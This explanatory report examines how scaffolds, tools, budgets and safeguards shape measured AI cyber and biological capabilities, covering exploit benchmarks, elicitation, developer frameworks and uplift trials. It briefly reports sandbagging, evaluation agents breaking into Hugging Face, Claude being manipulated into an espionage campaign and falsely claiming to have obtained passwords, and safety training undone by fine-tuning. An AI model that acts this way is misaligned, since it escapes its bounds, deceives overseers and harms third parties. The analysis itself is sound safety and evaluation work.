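Many models can spot a textbook mistake once a scaffold has given them the relevant code. But when the flaws are subtler or the task is a whole attack on a website, a better model finds more in the same scaffold, though the advantage over the best public models is smaller than Anthropic's announcement might suggest.

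### Triage

AISLE's argument looks strongest at the triage stage. When GPT-OSS-20b answered a single question, it raised a false alarm on the repaired FreeBSD function every time. With the same weights but several rounds of review inside AISLE's scanner, it passed the repaired code in all three runs and still found the flaw in two of three runs on the original.

An independent test of AISLE's scanner had less favorable results. For clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, a security researcher ran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Gemma 4 31B produced 30 findings that survived triage, but only one was a real defect, and it was not the famous flaw. GPT-OSS-20b produced 21 such findings, which did not include the famous flaw because the scanner had dropped it as uncertain. Gemma then found the flaw in all 17 repeat runs on the vulnerable file alone, so its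 earlier miss was probably due to chance, but the false alarms remained a problem.

The researcher then added a stage in which the same model had to trace each finding back to a point an attacker could reach. This cut Gemma's findings from 30 to 5 and GPT-OSS-20b's from 21 to 4. The new stage also kept the famous flaw each time the researcher fed it in. A person still had to check the remaining findings by hand.

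Conventional tools can do even better on some kinds of flaw. Anthropic's researchers use Address Sanitizer, a program that detects when other software misuses memory. With it, Opus 4.6 sent Mozilla 112 reports of flaws in Firefox, all of them genuine. Most of that reliability comes from the tool, and Opus 4.6 is much weaker than Mythos at building exploits. Address Sanitizer does not help with flaws that do not involve memory.

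It is unclear how good Mythos is at triage by itself. By 22 May 2026 it had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and judged 90.8% of those real, but the 1,900 are probably not a random sample, since Carlini and colleagues describe sending the most severe findings to reviewers first. Anthropic had also already filtered the candidates, and Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that nobody outside the company knows the false-alarm rate before that filtering.

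XBOW's testers found Mythos's judgment mixed. It rejected false alarms better than many earlier models, but it sometimes dismissed real flaws because the evidence did not meet its criteria exactly. When asked whether a script was safe to run on a customer's site, it answered correctly 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6.

### Building exploits

Anthropic has the stronger argument about turning a known flaw into a working attack. Its first evidence came from flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos, it produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic did not train Mythos specifically for this, and attributes the increase to general improvements in coding, reasoning and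 autonomy.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) was designed to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. It gave nine models 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, along with the repair for each. Every model worked in the same plain scaffold, with up to 300 turns per run and three runs per flaw. The top grade required running code of the attacker's choice with V8's normal defences switched on. The test does not measure scanning for flaws, because each model is given the flaw's location.

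Mythos reached the top grade on 18 of the 41 flaws, and the eight public models reached it on none. Lee and Brumley also ran GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, where it reached the top grade on one flaw. (*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's account of the test (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), gives two, citing the public leaderboard.) In the plain scaffold, GPT-5.5 had already reached every step except the last on the flaw Lee and Brumley report. Codex's clearer contribution was cutting the average cost of a run from $51 to $10.

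Changing the model therefore made a difference of 18 flaws, while changing the scaffold made a difference of one. But nobody ran Mythos in a vendor's scaffold on this test, so the interaction between model and scaffold is unknown. Even the plain scaffold gave each model a command line, a debugger, ready-built copies of V8 and an automatic grader that reported which steps the latest attempt had achieved. The test shows that Mythos needs no specialised scaffold for this work, but it did not measure what Mythos can do without tools.

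Lee and Brumley also tested automatic reminders for a model to submit its work, wrap up or keep going. With the reminders, GPT-5.5 reached the middle tier of the test on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. Mythos received 16 top grades, down from 18.

A larger test, by Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, covers 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Each model had two hours per flaw and started from an input that triggers it. In its main runs, with the standard defences switched off, the results were:

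| Model | Scaffold | Working exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Code | 157 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 15 |
| GLM-5.1 | Claude Code | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 54 |

Within Claude Code, the choice of model made at least a tenfold difference. Mythos had some help from an extra instruction file that the other models did not get. Cheng and colleagues describe the prompts as identical, which contradicts the paper. The file is unlikely to explain a gap of 142 exploits, but such a comparison should exclude this kind of scaffold change.

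More time did not close the gap either. Wang and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos up to six hours per flaw. Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about half an hour, at roughly 15 exploits, while Mythos was still producing new ones well after two hours. Goemans and colleagues count running time as a gain from outside the model, but here extra time helped little unless the model was able to use it.

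Mythos looks less exceptional beside GPT-5.5's 120 exploits than it does in *ExploitBench*. Much of the difference between the two sets of results may come from the defences. When Wang and colleagues switched the defences on and repeated the successful attacks, Mythos still succeeded on 45 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 21. In V8 alone, Mythos succeeded on 17 and GPT-5.5 on 3, which is closer to the *ExploitBench* pattern. On the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 led by 8 to 3.

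The researchers had special access that removed the companies' usual safety filters, and GPT-5.5 could build the exploits without them. They also tested it with the standard prompt and OpenAI's filters on, as in the product sold to the public. The filters blocked GPT-5.5 before its first tool call in 88.2% of cases, and it made no progress towards an exploit in the rest.

Companies that compete with Anthropic mostly accept its claim about exploits. Semgrep's *Mythos* identifies exploit building as the model's biggest advance, and Cloudflare, which tested Mythos on its own code, found a clear improvement in combining several flaws into a working demonstration. Fort says AISLE does not claim to match Mythos at building exploits. When he told small models about a space limit in the FreeBSD attack, none proposed Mythos's solution. Some suggested plausible alternatives, which nobody tested. He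 argues that exploit building matters less to defenders, who can simply repair each flaw. That is a good reason for a defender to buy AISLE's product, but it does not address Anthropic's worry about attackers.

### Attacks across a whole network

An attacker doesn't always need a model that can write exploits, because a scaffold can store exploits that people have already written. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built such a scaffold in *Incalmo* to test the defences of networks with many computers. They created 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines each, and counted an attack as successful if the attacker captured at least one important machine or file.

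In the first set-ups, models wrote commands directly. The best one, Claude Sonnet 4 with a prompt that a security expert helped write, succeeded in 3 of the 40 networks. An analysis of ten networks showed why these attempts failed. Between 47% and 90% of the commands were irrelevant to the goal, depending on the model and the network. Many relevant steps also failed because the model got the details wrong, and long records of earlier output piled up in the prompt.

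With Incalmo, the model chooses among five general tasks, such as scanning the network, moving to another machine or copying data out. Conventional programs carry out the details of each task, using established security tools and a library of known exploits. Other parts of the scaffold keep a map of what the attacker has learned, work out possible routes and maintain control of captured machines. The same Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks when it used Incalmo. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

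The model stayed the same when the result rose from 3 to 37, so the gain came from the scaffold. The tools seem to have supplied much of that gain themselves, rather than drawing out an ability the model already had. When Singer and colleagues had language models carry out the general tasks in place of the conventional programs, the models did badly. Changing the planning model mattered less. Even Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller and older model, succeeded in most of the networks with Incalmo.

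The model still contributed. Caldera, an established attack program with over 1,000 built-in actions and no language model, also made little headway in the networks where the researchers tested it. It wasted effort on irrelevant actions and often attacked its own machine. The comparison is rough, because Caldera is not the same as Incalmo without a model, but it suggests that a large store of techniques is of little use without something to plan how to use them. Incalmo's task was also easier than many real attacks, because the networks contained only known types of weakness and nobody was defending them.

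Newer models may need less of this help. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs two simulated multi-step attacks, and Anthropic reports that Mythos was the first model to complete both from start to finish. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement over earlier models on such simulations. The networks and scaffolds differ from those Singer and colleagues used, so these results don't show that Mythos can do on its own what Incalmo helps models do. But they are a reason not to assume that the gap between 3 and 37 would be as large with a 2026 model.

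Attackers had combined a model with ordinary tools before Mythos existed. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes a group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. It built a framework that divided each attack into small tasks and relied mainly on common open-source security tools, with little custom malware. It also persuaded Claude that the work was legitimate security testing.

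Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at a few important decisions. This estimate measures the share of labour, not how much of the capability came from the model. Claude needed the tools to scan the targets, and the group would have needed more skilled people to run the same tools without Claude. Claude also made mistakes that limited its usefulness, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. The account is Anthropic's own and does not compare the results with what the group could have done using the tools alone.

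## What a dangerous-capability evaluation result applies to

GPT-5.5 built 120 working exploits when Wang and colleagues tested it without OpenAI's safety filters, and none when they tested it with the filters on and the standard prompt. The results are consistent because a score applies to a configuration, not to a model alone. The configuration includes the model, the scaffold, the tools, the running budget (time, money or computing power), the number of attempts per task and the safeguards in force.

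Let S(w, c) be the score of weights w in configuration c, where c covers everything except the weights. Changing any part of c can change the score even if w stays the same.

Scores can also shift when an evaluator updates its own test. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with a revised set of tasks and different evaluation software. All the estimates changed somewhat, though they generally stayed within the earlier margins of error. METR did not re-estimate the other 19 models it had measured. Some were no longer publicly available, and the oldest, such as GPT-3, would have needed a substantially different scaffold for calling tools.

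### Two readings of the same score

One reading of a score is as an estimate of the most the weights could do. That quantity is

max S(w, c) over all c in C,

where C is the set of configurations that someone could realistically build. The other reading is as a description of one product, S(w, p), where p is the configuration a company sells.

If OpenAI had tested only the filtered version of GPT-5.5 and concluded that the model could not build exploits, that conclusion would have fairly described the product on that test but been badly wrong about the weights. The mistake would matter if someone stole the weights, bypassed the filters, or was given unfiltered access, as Wang and colleagues were.

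Conversely, a released product can be less capable than an estimate of the maximum suggests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company's model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest OpenAI defines. It said that "with the right tools and access" Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also said the most powerful cyber capabilities would remain limited to a small group of trusted testers. An ordinary subscriber therefore gets much less than the Critical label describes. How much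 less depends on how well the protections work, which needs a separate test.

An estimate of a model's maximum capability can also be too low for some products, because another company may connect the model to a tool that its developer never tried. Some behavior can be tested only in the finished product, such as whether an agent asks permission before it deletes a file.

### Elicitation step by step

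If an attacker could build the tested configuration, the result is a lower bound on what that attacker could achieve, apart from chance and grading errors. Better elicitation (getting the model to show what it can do) raises the bound. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model can break into the network of a small company, and builds 20 simulated networks to find out. The evaluator first tests the product as sold. It refuses every time and scores 0 out of 20. (All the scores in this example are invented.)

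The evaluator first removes refusals, because they are scored as failures even though the model didn't try the task. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on these evaluations, which it may have to train separately. In the example, this version breaks into 1 of 20 networks. A model may also do badly on purpose because it recognises a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI plans to find an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or, failing that, to assume a cautiously high estimate of the model's ability.

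The evaluator then adds a command line and a network scanner that any attacker could download, and the score rises to 4. The evaluator should choose tools based on a threat model, which describes who might attack and how. The score will be too low if the evaluator leaves out a tool the attacker has, and too high for that attacker if the evaluator includes one the attacker could never obtain. For biological weapons, OpenAI tests both whether a system gives useful information and whether it can work directly with relevant tools, such as those for ordering materials online.

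The evaluator then tunes the scaffold by rewriting the instructions and changing how the agent records what it has learned, and the score reaches 7. The evaluator should do this on separate practice networks, because a scaffold tuned on the test itself may end up fitted to the answers. Developers have sometimes skipped much simpler measures. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as prompting the model to reason step by step or best-of-N, which means generating several answers and keeping the best. It judged the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models to be low. But in Davidson and colleagues' survey, step-by-step reasoning improved performance as much as a large increase in training compute would, so leaving it out can lower a score considerably.

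The next step is to raise the budget. With ten times as long to run, the example agent breaks into 11 networks. The evaluator should plot the score against the budget, because a score that is still rising when the budget runs out partly reflects the limit the evaluator chose. Wang and colleagues allowed six hours per flaw, which was probably enough to show what Opus 4.6 could do in that scaffold, because its score had levelled off early, but perhaps not enough for Mythos.

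The number of attempts is part of the budget too. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A 2% chance of success per attempt becomes about an 87% chance of at least one success over 100 attempts. The 87% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed. If the first failure alerts the defenders, the 2% figure is more informative.

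The last step is to add a safety margin for everything the evaluator didn't try and for improvements after the test. Suppose the evaluator considers 15 networks dangerous. The model's result of 11 is below that threshold, but nobody knows how many more a better scaffold would add next year.

According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the original 2023 version included spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer, so that a model would trigger a warning well before further scaling made it dangerous. Anthropic dropped both in October 2024. It acknowledged that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. Version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, required a model without the stronger safeguards to be "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds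 but gave no number.

Several of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were each worth more than a sixfold increase in training compute. If an evaluator left out just one of comparable value, an entire buffer measured in training compute could disappear without any further training.

OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU, that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This seems a sensible rule for a developer that doubts its own tests, but it means a developer may announce that a model has crossed a threshold without having shown that the model has the capability.

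### Why one failure does not show that a capability is absent

A verified success shows that at least one configuration can do the task, but a failure shows only that the tested configuration did not do it on that occasion. The failure may have nothing to do with what the model knows, because the scaffold may have deleted a detail the model needed or stopped when a reply got too long. An evaluator who had tested Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench only with the CORE-Agent scaffold would have badly underestimated it.

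Chance also makes a failed test less conclusive. If a model fails all 50 of 50 independent attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 5.8%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Running more attempts in the test would narrow the range of plausible success rates, but only for the scaffold and tools tested.

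Some failures are good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If a model fails at a task much easier than a real attack, even with good tools and plenty of time, it is unlikely to manage the real attack. OpenAI uses some of its evaluations this way. A failure can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a pass does not establish that it has.

An evaluator can also test a bottleneck, a step without which the whole attack fails. In the network example, the evaluator could give the model a complete map of the network and a working password, and ask it only to move from one machine to the next. If the model still fails in several different scaffolds, with more time and after fine-tuning, the evaluator has good reason to think the weights lack that skill. That conclusion holds for a system only until someone builds a tool that performs the step. Incalmo did this for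 models that could plan an attack but kept getting the commands wrong.

### What an actor with given resources could elicit

Nobody can test every configuration, so an evaluator needs a way to choose which to include. Goemans and colleagues note that developers increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, instead of searching for the model's absolute limit. In the notation above, this replaces C with a smaller set, C(r, t), of the configurations that someone with resources r could build and run within time t.

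The evaluator might choose an individual with $500 and a week, and a criminal group with $50,000 and three months. The same weights then have two maximum scores, one for each. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost just under $20,000, which the group could afford but the individual could not. If a team of specialists spent a year building the evaluator's own scaffold, the score obtained with it may overstate what either could do soon after release.

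Evaluators can actually meet this standard. It also makes a negative result easier to interpret, because "no one with $500 could do this in a week" is a much narrower claim than "the model cannot do this". But the result depends heavily on which actor the evaluator assumes, and a developer that wanted a reassuring result could assume a weak actor.

The answer also goes out of date. An individual who could not have built the specialists' scaffold could download it the day they published it. Goemans and colleagues note that once people know how to build a scaffold, the method spreads freely, and they concede that developers may not anticipate every capability that others will elicit. They suggest that developers watch agent leaderboards, code-sharing sites and social media for new techniques, and retest released models when an important one appears. Gains from extra running time may be easier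 to forecast, because they are starting to show regular trends. For restricted resources such as classified data, Goemans and colleagues suggest building tests with national security authorities, though the results might not apply to anyone else's resources.

### What the developers' frameworks attach their thresholds to

The large developers publish frameworks that define levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires. The table compares Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

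| | What the thresholds describe | Tools and scaffolds in tests | What prompts a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "AI systems", including in one case how much people rely on them | Not specified | A report on all released models every three to six months; release of a significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI | Mostly models; at the highest cyber level, a "tool-augmented model" | The best scaffolds available, at the highest settings | A significant change in how it offers a model, such as major new features, fine-tuning or release of the weights; an agent that substantially advances the frontier |
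| Google DeepMind | Mostly models, by the help they could give to attackers | Scaffolding and other additions like those in systems that people will probably build | Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance |

The wording of a company's thresholds does not reliably show what the company measures. OpenAI writes most of its thresholds about "the model", but it tests the model inside a strong system. Its highest biological threshold includes a model that "can be connected to tools and equipment" to make a biological threat without human help, so a model can count as dangerous because of what it could do with equipment it may not yet have.

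Anthropic writes about "AI systems", but its policy does not define a standard system to test. The company says it cannot yet be highly specific in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. None of its four thresholds is specific to cyberattacks, even though cyber capability was a main reason for withholding Mythos.

One of the four thresholds depends explicitly on how a system is used. It covers AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets, are heavily relied on, and could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. The same weights could meet this threshold inside a major AI company, where they help train later models, but not in a product that answers questions about recipes. Testing the weights alone therefore could not show whether a model meets the threshold.

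Anthropic recommends that developers argue that neither use of their products nor theft of the weights will make catastrophic harm from chemical and biological weapons significantly more likely. A single score can't support both parts of this argument, because they need different evidence. The part about products needs evidence on how well the safeguards work. The part about theft needs an estimate of the most that a thief could do without those safeguards, and evidence that the weights are secure.

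OpenAI's internal rules now also depend on tools. In July 2026, agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company then paused the use of its frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After deciding on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level, OpenAI required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. It also promised to revise the *Preparedness Framework* to better reflect the environments in which models operate.

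The frameworks are weakest on changes made by outsiders. If another company publishes a scaffold that doubles a released model's success at hacking, the model's developer has not changed the model or how it is offered. OpenAI commits to monitoring new elicitation techniques and reassessing its evaluations "as needed", which leaves the decision to the company. Anthropic would presumably cover the scaffold in its next report, up to six months later. An earlier version of its policy required a new assessment after six months of accumulated improvements to a model, even if the company had not trained a new model. Google DeepMind's criteria could cover the scaffold if the company counts better results in other people's systems as an increase in the model's performance.

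### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is more explicit about outside systems. Developers can voluntarily sign it to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, and its safety and security chapter applies to models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Appendix 3.2 of that chapter requires developers, at a minimum, to match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. Developers must also match the context in which they expect others to use the model, including equivalent scaffolding and access to tools.

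A developer works out the expected context by considering the systems it plans for the model and those others already build around similar models. If thousands of companies run similar models as coding agents with a command line, a test in a bare chat window would not meet the standard. But a developer can match only the systems it knows about, so the provision offers little protection against a secret scaffold or one that nobody has invented yet.

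The Code also requires a developer to update its report on a model if it has reason to believe that its grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold. Changes that can undermine those grounds include further training, access to additional tools and more computing power at the time of use. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed to reassess the reports on its most capable models at least every six months and to revise them if new integrations increase the risk.

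The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" in designating it as a model with systemic risk under the Act. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

Some risks may be hard to assess before release, whatever tools the evaluator provides. For influence operations, such as campaigns to manipulate an election, OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often a better response than testing the model beforehand.

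### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove the safeguards, fine-tune the model and connect it to any tool they have. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, have proposed a way to judge such releases. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends assessing "the upper envelope of what the weights make possible", meaning the most capability that a well-resourced actor could extract from them.

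The case for this standard rests on how modified models spread. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single powerful computer, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to the developer itself. A release reaches all four at once. An ordinary user may be unable to remove a model's safety training, but a professional team can do it once and publish the result for everyone to download. What ordinary users can do with a released model therefore depends partly on what more capable actors are willing to share.

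Safety training offers limited protection against this. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples undid it. Other researchers defeated leading "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. A test that only sends prompts to the released model can miss these weaknesses. The framework therefore recommends tampering tests, in which evaluators modify the weights as an attacker would and then measure the modified model's capabilities.

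Removing hazardous material from the training data appears to be a longer-lasting safeguard, because fine-tuning cannot easily draw out knowledge the model never learned. But a model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information it finds with a search tool. Even a thorough test of the model alone would miss this capability, so the evaluator has to test the model with search as well.

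The worst-case standard is most convincing for changes that attackers can copy easily, such as a fine-tuned version or a published scaffold. It is less convincing for gains that depend on large amounts of computing power or a private laboratory, because an actor who has these cannot share them by uploading a file. Running the largest open-weight models already takes substantial computing power and expertise, and Tse and colleagues accept that this concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. For such gains, estimating what each type of actor could elicit is more accurate than assuming a single worst case.

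A worst-case score can also overstate how much risk a release adds. If other available models already offer the same capability, releasing one more adds little risk. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a model with existing alternatives and using lighter checks for models well below the frontier. They also warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, even if each looks acceptable by itself.

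The framework calls for retesting after a material change in a model's training, architecture, tool use, agent capabilities or form of release. After a worrying result, a company can restrict access to a model it runs on its own service, but it can't recall an open-weight model that is already public. Developers of open-weight models therefore have good reason to do more of the testing before release and to leave a wider safety margin. They can also release a model in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. Selected security partners evaluated it first, and the company published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

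### Published safety results for agents

Developers publish far more about the safety of their models than most agent companies publish about their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. The researchers found no published results from the company's own safety tests for 25 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Among the 13 most autonomous agents, there were published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

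All four come from companies that also train the underlying models. Most of the other agents in the index run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model from another company. The index records only public information, so some of their makers may have run tests without publishing the results. But a customer checking whether such an agent is safe will often find only a report on the model it runs on.

Even an excellent evaluation report on a model may not apply to a customer's system. Suppose company A tests its model with a command line and a standard scaffold, and company B then gives the same model a network scanner, a library of exploits and permission to run overnight. A's results are a lower bound on what the model can do, but they don't measure what B's agent can do or the effect of any safeguards that B has added or removed. Goemans and colleagues suggest that B should run its own evaluations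 if its system is significantly more capable than the model alone, and that A can help by explaining what its tests were for and where they fall short. To find out whether its system is that much more capable, B has to test the agent and the model on the same tasks.

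## Measuring uplift against internet access

A test that runs an agent by itself leaves out the person who might use it. With biological weapons in particular, evaluators worry less about an AI system acting alone than about it helping someone who would otherwise fail. They measure this help as uplift, the increase in success that access to AI gives people over a stated comparison. The usual comparison is internet access alone:

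uplift = (success rate with AI and internet) − (success rate with internet alone).

A beginner can try a task for the first time only once, either with AI or without it, so researchers randomly assign participants to two groups and compare the results. If participants chose their own group, people who were good with computers might prefer the AI group, and their skill would look like uplift. With random assignment, any differences between the groups in skill, motivation or anything else besides the AI are due to chance, and they matter less as the groups get larger.

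### A worked example

Suppose 20 of 200 beginners with only internet access complete a laboratory task (10%), compared with 50 of 200 who also have an AI system (25%). The uplift is 15 percentage points. Researchers may instead report the ratio of the two rates, which is 2.5, or the odds ratio, which is 3. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so they are 25/75 with AI and 10/90 without it.

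These measures are easy to confuse. A rise from 50% to 75% also has an odds ratio of 3, but the success rate is only 1.5 times as high. A rise from 0.1% to 0.25% makes the success rate 2.5 times as high, as in the original example, but adds three successes in 2,000 attempts.

Now suppose the researchers repeat the trial after search engines have started putting AI-written answers above their results. The control group uses these answers, and its success rate rises to 20%. The AI group uses the same model as before and still succeeds 25% of the time. The uplift has fallen to 5 points and the ratio to 1.25, so a developer that looked only at the uplift might wrongly conclude that its model had become safer.

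*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns of this problem. It adds that participants in the control group may read AI-written web pages, or use a chatbot at home after a session. Some developers therefore fix the baseline at an earlier date. Anthropic has described its control condition as "2023 level online resources", and OpenAI defines one of its biological thresholds relative to the tools available in 2021. A fixed date stops the baseline from rising, but each year researchers will find it harder to recreate the internet of 2021, and they can't recruit people who have never learned anything from a chatbot.

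### The internet as a baseline and as a tool

In the formula, both groups have internet access. But many AI systems can also search the internet, so in the AI group it is both a resource for the person and a tool for the model. Suppose the system finds an obscure paper, reads it and explains the one paragraph that matters. The control group could have opened the same paper, but nobody in it knew what to search for. The whole benefit then counts as uplift from AI, even though the information was on the internet and not in the model's weights.

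This is reasonable if the aim is to decide whether to release the product, because the person did get help that a search engine alone would not have given. But it is a poor guide to what the weights can do. To separate the model's contribution from that of its search tool, researchers could add a third group that uses the same model with the tool switched off but can still search by hand. If 18% of that group succeeded in the invented trial, 8 of the 15 points would come from the model without search and 7 from connecting it to search. Those 7 points would depend on how well the model uses search, since the control group had a search engine too. None of the three large trials described below included such a group.

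Specialised biological design programs raise the same difficulty. These are models trained on data such as DNA or protein sequences, and *AI for Biologists* (2026) describes how agents built on general language models can call them as tools. Once someone has packaged such a program in a standard format, any compatible agent can use it. If the AI group has an agent with a design program and the control group has only the internet, the measured uplift combines the contributions of the program and the language model. If the control group also gets the program, the uplift shows what the language model adds. That could still be a lot, because a beginner may not know how to operate the program.

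Uplift also depends on the rest of the system. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that the scaffold of a biological AI system can give users help that the model's own restrictions would have blocked. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), changing the user interface alone could increase or reduce uplift. An uplift figure is therefore specific to the system, the kind of user and the baseline tested.

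### Three recent trials

The largest recent trials gave beginners very different kinds of work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), they worked in a real laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), they answered questions and did programming tasks on a computer. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by a team mostly from Amazon (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), they wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and specialists graded the plans.

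| | Participants | Control group's tools | AI group's tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience | Search engines, databases, YouTube and other sites, with AI tools blocked, including AI summaries in search results | The same, plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 biology novices | Ordinary internet search, with AI summaries avoided | Several leading models, plus Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, at most once an hour |
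| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people with little or no training in the relevant field | A traditional search engine | A model that Amazon had not yet released |

### In the laboratory

The trial by Hong and colleagues ran for eight weeks in summer 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus of a kind common in gene therapy, and measure RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

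The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks (cells, DNA assembly and virus production). In the AI group, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the control group (6.6%), an uplift of −1.4 percentage points. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

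The interval is wide because almost everyone failed. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With the rates they saw, the trial had a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, which is the size of the effect in the invented example. It had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect, but it could not show that AI had no effect.

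There were signs of a smaller benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded and 55.3% of the control group did, a difference of 13.5 points that fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger and significant, but excluding those who left early weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives. More of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A later analysis pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

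The models helped least where the work depended on exact sequences. For DNA assembly, they often gave participants the wrong sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised systems, such as Biomni Lab, make far fewer errors of this kind, and they warn against using the trial's results to estimate what models could do with more scaffolding and tools. The trial tested mid-2025 models with people who had four hours of training in using them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

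### On a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested models of about the same generation and found a much larger effect. Across eight sets of biology tasks, access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. The abstract describes this as "4.16× more accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

On one test of practical virology, novices with AI scored 27.7% and novices without it scored 5.1%. Experts without AI had scored 22.2%, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices could take much longer.

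The main exception shows how much the baseline matters. In a long virology design task, the researchers gave both groups the paper that described the method, and the control group scored slightly higher than the AI group (58% against 53%). Zhang and colleagues suspect that, with the paper supplied, the task tested reading the right source rather than finding it. If so, the AI's usual advantage came largely from finding the source. Missing instructions and refusals by some models also complicate the comparison.

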